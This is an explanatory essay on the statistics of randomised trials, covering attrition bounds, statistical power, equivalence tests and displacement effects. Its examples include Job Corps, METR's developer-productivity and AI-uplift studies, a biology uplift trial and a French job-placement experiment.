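The effect is therefore between 2 and 10 points, but only for people who would have provided a result whichever group they were assigned to. These bounds account only for missing results, so a small trial also needs a margin of error around each one. If the controls had provided more results than the treatment group, the researchers would trim the controls instead.

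The range is fairly narrow largely because of the one-direction assumption. Lee describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that drops this assumption. Only 10 of every 100 treated people have no result, so at most 10 of the 72 controls with results could be people who would have dropped out if treated. That leaves at least 62 who would have stayed either way. Trimming both groups to 62 gives a range from −2 to about 14 points, which includes zero. This alternative works only if the shares with results in the two groups add up to more than 100%.

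The most cautious approach is to fill in every missing score with the worst or best possible value. On a test marked from 0 to 100, the effect for all participants could then be anywhere from −13 to 25 points.

### Wages in Job Corps

Lee wanted to know whether Job Corps raised hourly wages or only helped people work more. But even a perfect survey could record wages only for people who had jobs, and the programme changed who had one. Employment was lower in the programme group than in the control group during the first half of the four-year follow-up, while many participants were in training, and higher during the second half.

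Missed interviews seem to have mattered much less. By week 90, 82.2% of the controls had complete records of earnings and hours, and the share in the programme group was 0.3 percentage points lower. Under the one-direction assumption, a difference this small can cause little bias.

In week 90 wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet Lee's bounds put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. The range is narrow because nearly the same share of each group had a job, which left almost nothing to trim. By the end of the fourth year the shares with a job differed more, and after allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out only effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. The cautious approach of filling in missing wages with extreme values gave a range from −0.75 to 0.80 in log wages, or from roughly halving wages to more than doubling them.

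Lee concluded that the programme probably raised wages, especially since participants had lost work experience while training. But *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), which replicates the analysis, notes that Lee found a statistically significant effect only at week 90.

The week-90 result also depends heavily on the assumption. Equal employment rates could mean that the programme didn't change who was working, or that it helped some people into jobs while leading as many others not to work. In Lee's plausible example of the second possibility, a counsellor persuades somebody to continue their education instead of taking a job.

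Employment results alone can't test the assumption, but data on applicants' backgrounds can reveal some violations. The assumption is false if the programme raises employment among one kind of applicant and lowers it among another. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) reports a violation in week 45 and omits the bounds for that week. Some trainees were probably still at a centre then, while others had finished and were looking for work.

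*Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) lets the direction vary between kinds of applicant. Under that weaker assumption, the basic bounds for week 208 become much wider and include zero, although using more background data narrows them again. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs an example in which a small violation of Lee's assumption leads his bounds to exclude the true effect, which is zero. Relaxing the assumption slightly gives a range from −0.04 to 1.53, which includes zero.

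### METR's late-2025 study

METR's second trial of AI and software development lost people and tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust its estimate.

The trial began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. Ten had taken part in METR's early-2025 trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI, and the trial produced data on more than 800 tasks. The main change for participants was lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150.

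When the returning developers could use AI, their tasks took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on a software practitioner's blog, objects that people were already citing the 18% as a finding, even though METR had said the data were too compromised for that.

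Six of the 16 developers in the early 2025 trial, which found a 19% slowdown, are missing from the later figure of an 18% reduction, so the difference between the two results is not a reliable measure of how much AI improved. The improvement was larger than that difference if the six stayed away because they depended on AI, but it could have been larger or smaller if they stayed away because of the pay.

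By late 2025 many developers were using AI agents, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision. More of the developers METR approached said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some participants were also less likely to finish a task once METR had ruled out AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks.

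### Which losses trimming can address

Trimming can't correct for developers who declined to join or tasks that developers held back, because both were missing before assignment. The share to trim is calculated from the difference between the two groups in the share of results recorded, and a task that nobody submitted belongs to neither group. If developers had finished every task they submitted, the share to trim would have been zero, however many tasks they had held back.

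Unfinished tasks are different because METR had already assigned them. Suppose developers finished 95% of the tasks with AI and 85% of those without it. The researchers would calculate the time savings twice, once after dropping the slowest 10.5% or so of the finished AI tasks and once after dropping the fastest 10.5% instead. These would be the largest and smallest time savings consistent with the data. The bounds would apply only to tasks that developers would have finished both with and without AI.

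The one-direction assumption could fail even here, because an agent might make a mess of the code and lead developers to give up on some tasks they would have finished by hand. METR could also reduce the problem by asking developers to finish abandoned tasks, or by measuring the share of tasks finished within a week.

A developer who quits halfway can cause both kinds of loss. Any assigned tasks still open are left unfinished, and tasks the developer would have submitted later never enter the trial.

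Trimming deals with missing data, so it can't fix two of the trial's other problems, which were inaccurate times and differences in quality that made work hard to compare. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

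### Why the estimate is probably too low

To see how much held-back tasks can matter, suppose developers submit 60% of their tasks, on which AI saves 10% of the time. They hold back the other 40%, on which it would save 50%. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 50% = 26%.

A perfectly run trial would measure 10%, which is correct for the submitted tasks but much too low for all of the developers' work. If the held-back tasks take three times as long as the others, as the two-hour example suggests they might, AI saves about 37% of total working time.

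METR argues that its estimate is likely to be a lower bound because the trial was missing the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks on which participants expected it to save the most time. METR adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias, but the most active users of AI may be the ones people most want to know about.

The argument holds only if the developers' expectations are at least roughly right. If AI would have slowed them down by 10% on the held-back tasks in the example, the average saving would be only 2%, and the trial's estimate would have been too high. Developers in METR's earlier trial were badly wrong about the average effect of AI, but they might still have known which tasks it would help with most.

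METR's published data allow a partial check, because developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before they knew which it would be. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the others. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, but only modestly, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation to find larger effects and gave no margins of error.

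TFD also estimated a 25% reduction for the developer who gained most. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that their gains would have been near the top of what the trial observed, which gave an overall reduction of about 20%. Half is probably too high for the tasks, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, and most of them presumably submitted others. But the missing gains may have been larger than any in the sample, since the task that would take two hours instead of 20 implies a 90% saving. The 20% therefore illustrates how large the bias could be, but it isn't a corrected estimate.

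The argument that the estimate is a lower bound also addresses only selection. Chance could have made the estimate too high, and inaccurate times could have made it too high or too low. METR seems right that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but its belief is based more on conversations with participants than on the trial.

### Redesigning the trial

METR's proposed changes each deal with some of these losses, usually at the price of another weakness.

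Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would keep the basic design. Someone who won't give up AI for half of several months' work might give it up for a few days. But costs could rise quickly. At $50 an hour, METR pays $100 for the task that takes two hours with AI, and $1,000 for the 20 hours it takes without AI. METR expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort. In its early-2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, but it suggests that a modest fee won't persuade many people to work without AI.

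A trial could instead randomise developers rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then not have to worry about a particular task being assigned to the no-AI condition. But people who refuse to do half their work without AI are even less likely to risk doing all of it that way, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Developers would also have to list their tasks before learning their group. If they chose tasks afterwards, those with AI might pick different work, and this selection would bias the comparison, which it does not do when tasks are chosen first and then randomised.

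Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back the tasks that AI would help with most. METR tried this in a pilot in late 2026, along with a change that made the trial easier to join. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave each participant either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. Participants then had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

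Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so enthusiasts had much less reason to stay away. The pilot partly answers the doubt raised in the blog commentary about whether anyone can still run a practical controlled experiment now that everybody uses AI. But it measures only the newer model's improvement over the older one, on one task with an easily measured result.

Another design from job training research is randomised encouragement, which McConnell and colleagues describe. Everyone may use the service, but a randomly chosen group gets extra information or incentives to do so. For example, a software company could offer a random half of its staff coaching in AI agents. The design works only if the coaching affects their work solely by changing how they use AI. Enthusiasts would have no reason to refuse to take part, but the design would reveal little about them, because they would use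 AI just as much without the encouragement.

Tests of AI agents working alone avoid the problem because they have no human participants. METR plans to keep building these tests, but like other benchmarks, they don't measure uplift.

### Evidence without a control group

METR also plans to rely more on surveys and on records of how people use AI. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they have selection problems too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

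In an exploratory analysis of transcripts from January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with the coding agent Claude Code. The selection runs in the opposite direction from the trial, because developers in the trial held back tasks that suited AI especially well, whereas the transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give to it. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The range between this limit and the trial's likely lower bound is very wide, and the two studies cover different people.

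Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produced. By the second quarter of 2026, each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa assumed that it had taken half of researchers' time and used a standard economic model in which

gain in research output = (gain in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

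The estimated gain barely changes if other research work is somewhat harder or easier to replace with extra code. It depends more on how useful the code is. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as long for the same functions, the estimated gain falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but colleagues at METR disagree with the model and the conclusion.

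Measuring a whole company's progress doesn't require volunteers. METR took this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data, staff surveys and interviews over 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

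Developers could not hide tasks from this assessment, but it had no control group, so METR had to judge how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace doubled and the other 20% of the increase would have happened anyway, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

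That figure of 1.2 is the counterfactual, and outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

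## What a small study can show and how long its result holds

A study that keeps all of its participants may still have too few of them to reveal a real effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably detect. By convention, "probably" means 80% of the time and "detect" means getting a statistically significant result at the 5% level. With n people in each of two groups and a success rate of p among the controls,

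minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the groups, if success rates are similar in both. A difference counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would measure a smaller difference by chance and miss the threshold. For 80% of studies to reach it, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes it 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

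For a job training trial with 100 people in each group and 65% of the controls finding work, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 19 percentage points. Detecting the 2-point effect that such courses typically have would take about 8,900 people in each group. Halving the minimum detectable effect requires four times as many people.

In the Active Site trial of novices doing laboratory work, 6.6% of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks. According to the formula, AI would have had to raise this rate by about 11 points, to about 18%, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The approximation is rough at such low counts, partly because results vary more in a group with an 18% success rate than in one with 6.6%. Allowing for this raises the required increase to about 14 points for the one-sided test that the researchers used, or 16 for a two-sided test.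 Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17.5%.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the actual rates. At the planned rates, 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. When success rates are lower, a trial can detect a smaller difference in percentage points, but that difference is a larger multiple of the control group's rate. At the planned control rate, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 18 percentage points, which would roughly double the success rate. At the actual control rate, it gives 11 points, which would nearly triple it.

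### What a null result excludes

Once a study has results, its confidence interval is more informative than its minimum detectable effect, which describes the design. In the Active Site trial, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. The 95% interval, calculated with a method suited to small counts, runs from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. That excludes the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for, but not a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would double the number of novices who succeed.

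"AI made no significant difference" is a much weaker claim than "AI made no difference". To support something close to the second claim, researchers can use an equivalence test. Before the study, they choose a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. A small, noisy study tends to find no significant difference in an ordinary test, but it tends to fail an equivalence test because its estimate is too imprecise to rule out effects larger than the margin.

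For misuse, only the upper limit on uplift matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful does not add to the risk. In the Active Site trial, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 5.4 points, which rules out uplift of 10 points but narrowly fails to rule out 5. If the model had no true effect and controls succeeded at the same rate as in that trial, a study would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out uplift of 5 points, and about 1,900 per group for 2 points.

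Choosing the margin is the hard part. It should depend on how many people might attempt the attack and how much harm each success would do. A researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can set it wide enough for almost any study to pass.

### Borrowing strength from other tasks

When few people succeed at a task, evidence from related tasks can help. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the five laboratory tasks came from a Bayesian model that uses partial pooling. This moves each task's estimate towards the average for all the tasks, and moves noisy estimates further. In its simplest form,

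pooled estimate = w × the task's own estimate + (1 − w) × the average across tasks,

w = V ÷ (V + SE²),

where V is the variance of the true effects between tasks and SE is the standard error of the task's own estimate. Suppose AI appears to lower success on one task by 10 points, with a standard error of 20, while the average effect across tasks is a gain of 8 points. If true effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, w is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. The pooled estimate is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 8 = 4.4, so an apparent loss has become a small gain.

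Similarly, in the trial, the raw success rate for the core sequence was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it, but the model's estimate was 1.32 times as high, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. Under the model, the estimated probability that AI helped was 78%.

Pooling the tasks is reasonable if AI's effect on one laboratory task helps predict its effect on the others, which is debatable here. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences wrong in the cloning task, so a gain in one may be a poor guide to the other. Hong and colleagues got similar overall estimates from several versions of their statistical model, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. The pooled figure is a sensible estimate for a typical task but weaker evidence about any particular one.

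### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study that finds a significant effect has probably overestimated it. Suppose AI raises success by 4 points and the standard error is also 4 points, about what it was in the Active Site trial. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 8 points in either direction, so any significant gain is at least double the true effect. The study has a 17% chance of finding a significant effect, and the size of a significant estimate is on average 2.5 times the true effect.

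*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the size of the true effect. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the overstatement is only about 12%. It becomes serious when power falls below 50%. Below about 10%, a significant result also has a considerable chance of having the wrong sign.

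Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people that appeared to show that attractive parents have more daughters. Among the firstborn children of the most attractive parents, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Other research on birth ratios has found differences of around one percentage point, or up to three during famines. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference about eightfold on average. Even a sample of nearly 3,000 was far too small to measure an effect of that size reliably.

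The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because using the study's own exaggerated estimate would make its statistical power look higher than it is. In job training, decades of trials provide that effect size. If a new course appears to raise employment by 15 percentage points when the typical effect is 2, an evaluator should suspect luck. Research on AI uplift has few comparable estimates, and they quickly become outdated.

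*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's approach, recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and adjusting estimates for the bias created by selecting significant results. The first suggestion suits uplift studies well, because a developer could test both whether uplift is above 5 points and whether it is below 5. A small study would often establish neither, and reporting that would describe its result accurately.

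### When no harm appears

Some harms are so rare that none may occur in a study. If each test has a probability r of ending in harm, the chance that n tests all end without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n tests without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in clinical trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It also applies to software. If 300 attempts to extract dangerous instructions from a model all fail, up to 1% of such attempts, or 1,000 in 100,000, might still succeed. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 attempts with no successes. One success in n attempts raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

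The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request count as far fewer than 300 independent tests, and finding no failures with amateur testers doesn't put a limit on what experts could do. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. A study without a reliable way to detect a harm can record zero events even when the harm is common.

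The upper limit can be far above the actual rate. Thirty clean tests give a limit of 10% even for something that never happens, so a high limit may only mean that few tests have been run.

### What the biology trial cost and what people expected

The Active Site trial's sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR and one of the trial's senior authors, writes that four new frontier models launched in that time. Participants could use two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but they got Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The paper came out the following February. By then, its result covered models at least six months old, used by Boston-area novices who were mostly undergraduates.

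The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because he estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on each new model, but benchmarks now tend to become too easy for models within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model in the same trial adds little to the total. He thinks people who can run such a study well are scarcer than money.

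The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
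| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do, with or without AI. The groups were small, so their ranking may be partly luck. Experts underestimated novices at cell culture. Many assumed that novices would need a mentor to learn it, but 55% of the controls managed without one. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, a cheap way to avoid planning a trial around the wrong success rate.

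The result changed opinions only slightly. Forecasters had given a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards, the median forecast was 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. That small change seems about right for a study that rules out large effects on one kind of attacker but not moderate ones.

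Their forecasts for repeat trials look less sensible. The median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, although one extra success in a group of 77 changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The forecasters had just seen the 2025 result and each other's predictions, and they seem to have treated a noisy figure as a reliable starting point. Parry and colleagues also note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

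### Trials twice a year

AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial on each one. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. If one trial found no uplift from models that score 60% on a benchmark, and the next found 15 points of uplift from models that score 80%, a developer whose new model scores 75% would have some idea how much uplift to expect from it before the next trial.

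This works only if the developer can reverse a release. If a trial later shows a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, but one that has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take them back. Righetti adds that the approach also fails if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. Safeguards take months to build, so he argues that companies should have them ready before any trial shows they are needed.

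The proposal is better than relying on benchmarks alone, but trials as small as the first would calibrate the benchmarks poorly. The difference between two trials' estimates has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either estimate. If both trials had the Active Site trial's size and success rate, uplift would have to change by about 16 percentage points for researchers to have a good chance of noticing. Two trials a year would also produce only six points on the curve in three years, and the benchmark might be obsolete by then. Larger trials that test several models at once would help more than frequent small ones. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out.

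### The dispute over randomised trials

All of this assumes that randomised trials deserve their reputation. The economist James Heckman is one of their best-known critics, but his *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (2020) describes the case for them as "powerfully simple and convincing". Researchers only have to compare averages, which everyone understands. LaLonde had also persuaded many economists by showing that the alternatives gave very different answers.

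Heckman's main objection is that randomisation can change what it measures. A training centre that must turn away some applicants by lottery has to recruit more widely, and may end up with different trainees than usual. METR's second software trial had a similar problem, because developers who might have to work without AI held back the tasks where it helped most.

He also argues that a government can answer only some of its questions with an average. The average may be little help in predicting what would happen if training became compulsory, or in explaining why people apply and drop out. Studies of AI misuse have the same limit. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed. An uplift study recruits people and gives them a task, so it can estimate how AI changes their chance of success, but not how many more people would attempt an attack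 because AI made it look feasible.

Randomising doesn't guarantee a simple analysis either. The first large experiments in economics, beginning in 1968, tested a negative income tax, which gives poor families a guaranteed payment and taxes their earnings at a single low rate. Many participants dropped out or didn't comply. In simple comparisons, the payments appeared to have hardly reduced work. When the economist John Cogan used statistical methods to correct for selection, he found much larger reductions. Heckman thinks that a later generation of researchers forgot these lessons.

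In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) focus on whether results apply outside the trial. A good trial gives a credible average effect for the people in it, but a decision often concerns other people. In a short version of the argument, Equitable Growth's *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials*, they call success in one situation "exceedingly weak evidence" that a treatment will work the same way elsewhere.

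The average effect a trial finds depends on who takes part. Suppose AI raises success by 10 points among science students and has no effect on anyone else. A trial in which 80% of participants are science students would find an average effect of 8 points. In a population where 20% are, the average would be 2 points. Both averages are correct, but anyone who applied the trial's average to that population would overestimate the effect fourfold.

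Deaton and Cartwright also point out that randomisation doesn't make two groups identical or guarantee a precise estimate. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, rejects their criticisms of internal validity as repeats of old, invalid ones, but thinks much better of what they say about generalising. Senn seems right on both counts. The standard error already allows for chance differences between the groups, so these are a reason to report margins of error and run larger trials. Differences between the people in a trial and everyone else matter when generalising, and the standard error doesn't cover them.

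In *Comments On*, a reply to Deaton and Cartwright, Imbens (2018) argues that experiments have made empirical economics much more credible since the mid-1980s. He worries that Deaton and Cartwright's paper could lead researchers to pay less attention to whether an effect is causal. He and Athey argued earlier that non-experimental studies generalise no better than experiments, which is a reason to prefer a trial to an observational study of the same people. But if its selection bias is modest, a large observational study of the population of interest may be more useful than a small trial of a different population.

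### Carrying a result to other people and other models

Researchers can sometimes adjust for differences between a trial's participants and the target population. In the example with science students, they could estimate the effect separately for each group and reweight the results to match the target population. This requires enough people from each group in the trial, and it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

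Taking part in a trial can also affect how people perform. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials in the presence of trial engagement effects* (2024) shows that researchers can still estimate the effect in ordinary conditions if being in the trial doesn't change the treatment's effect, measured as either a difference or a ratio. For example, if pay and supervision add 5 percentage points to the success rate of both groups, the difference between the groups stays the same and still applies outside the trial. The Active Site trial may not meet this condition, because everyone received four hours of training in using AI, which could help only the participants who then had access to AI. The trial may therefore overstate uplift for people without such training.

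A more common worry is that trials understate how much AI helps, because participants use models less well than determined people will after months of practice. Righetti raises this possibility and notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of a failed experiment. Outside developers may also build tools that make a model more useful. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few years with the same model. A trial with beginners measures current use, although safety decisions often depend on what people could do with that added experience.

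Some evidence from the Active Site trial counts against a large effect of practice with AI. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images. Prior experience with AI made no clear difference to how much AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. But these comparisons are imprecise, heavy users may have been the ones who were struggling, and nobody in the trial had a year of practice.

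A trial could test this worry by adding a third group that gets the same models and several weeks of coaching. The first result would be more reassuring if coached novices did no better than those given only the models, and closer to a lower bound if they did much better. Even then, a ready-made laboratory and unfiltered models, like those in the Active Site trial, could make a trial overstate the risk. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

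Deaton and Cartwright recommend finding out why a treatment works by combining trials with theory and other methods. For AI, this is probably the best way to apply a result from one model to the next. For instance, the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the Active Site transcripts may become rarer as models improve, while failures due to unsteady hands may not. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these causes of failure.

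### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns much of this into a checklist of 33 items under five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical conclusion validity (whether the data support the claimed effect) and transparency. The table lists the items most relevant to small samples and short-lived results.

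| Weakness | Items | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | 9, 26 | Calculate the sample size in advance and state the minimum detectable effect for the main outcome |
| Nulls read as proof of no effect | 3, 9, 19 | Decide beforehand what effect would matter, consider an equivalence test and say in the abstract which kind of test the study uses |
| False or exaggerated findings | 1, 2, 5 | Require p < 0.005 for new claims, report intervals and publish data that others can combine |
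| Results that may not carry over | 6, 8, 10 | Define the target population, plan comparisons between subgroups and say where the findings don't apply |
| Differences in AI skill | 10, 33 | Measure AI experience before assigning groups and report it |
| Models that change | 29 | Check whether updates during the study affected the result |

Following item 9 would make most uplift studies much larger. It suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better figure is available. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at the stricter 0.005 threshold takes about 170 to 300 people per group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. Testing whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

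The 0.005 threshold is the most questionable item for safety work. The paper justifies it on the grounds that early false positives could damage a new field. But a study with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the 5% level has only a 50% chance at the stricter one. If the question is whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. The strict threshold also makes exaggeration worse in small studies, because only the largest estimates pass it. In the earlier example with a true effect of 4 points, the average significant estimate would be 3.2 times the true effect instead of 2.5 times. An equivalence test with a margin based on the possible harm would suit the weapons question better, and item 9 allows for one.

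The checklist items on whether results carry over mostly require researchers to state the limits of their findings. If researchers measure participants' AI experience in advance, they can reweight a result for more skilled users, provided the study included some. No item provides a way to predict uplift from a model that didn't exist during the study. The paper acknowledges that AI systems change faster than traditional experiments can follow, that smaller teams may struggle to meet the guidelines, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better research.

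## When gains or harms move elsewhere

A larger trial measures the difference between two groups more precisely, but that difference may still not be the net effect. Suppose a shop has one vacancy and Carla would normally get it, but Dev takes a course on job interviews and gets it instead. If Dev is in the treatment group and Carla is in the control group, the trial records a success with the course and a failure without it, although the shop employs one person either way.

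Economists call this displacement, where a gain for the people treated comes at the expense of others, or a harm moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. Displacement violates the assumption that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else receives the treatment. Carla would have had a job if the course didn't exist, so her result doesn't show what would have happened without it. An evaluator who compares the two groups therefore counts her loss as part of the benefit.

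### Separating gains from losses

To separate the two, evaluators need a third group, made up of people in a similar labour market where nobody gets the programme. Let T be the employment rate of the treated, U the rate of untreated people in the same market, and N the rate in the market without the programme. Then

T − U = (T − N) + (N − U).

The left side is what an ordinary trial measures, often called the naive effect. On the right, T − N is the gain to the treated and N − U is the loss to the untreated. If s is the share of people treated, the effect on the whole market is

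market effect = s × (T − N) − (1 − s) × (N − U).

Suppose 20% of people have jobs in markets without the programme. In markets where the programme treats half the people, 23% of the treated and 18% of the untreated have jobs. Comparing these two groups gives a naive effect of 5 percentage points, made up of a 3-point gain for the treated and a 2-point loss for the untreated. Employment in the market as a whole rises by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points.

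In a market of 1,000 people, 205 now have jobs instead of 200. An evaluator who saw only this market would multiply the 5-percentage-point employment gap between treated and untreated people by the 500 people treated, and credit the programme with 25 jobs rather than 5. At $1,000 per person treated, each additional job would seem to cost $20,000, when it costs $100,000.

Researchers cannot tell from the naive effect alone how much of it is displacement. The effect would also be 5 points if 25% of the treated and 20% of the untreated had jobs, which would mean no displacement and a market gain of 2.5 points. It would still be 5 points if the rates were 22.5% and 17.5%, but the programme would then have added no jobs.

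### The French experiment

In 2007 the French government started paying private agencies to help young graduates find work. The graduates were under 30 and had at least two years of higher education, and most had been out of work for six months or more. Each got a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. The agency received 25% of its fee when a graduate enrolled, 40% when they signed a job contract for at least six months, and the rest if they were still working six months later.

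Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, evaluated the scheme with a two-step design. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar ones. Within each set, they randomly assigned one market each to offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would receive the offer. The markets at 0% provide the missing third group.

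The table shows the effects after eight months on the 11,806 survey respondents who had not reported having a job at the start. The outcome is a long-term job, meaning a permanent contract or one for at least six months. Figures are in percentage points. "Offered" includes people who turned the programme down, and only 43% took part.

| | Offered, compared with others in the same markets | Not offered, compared with markets without the programme | Offered, compared with markets without the programme |
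|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.5 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Men | 3.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| Women | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Weak labour markets | 6.6 | −7.7 | −1.1 |
| All other markets | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

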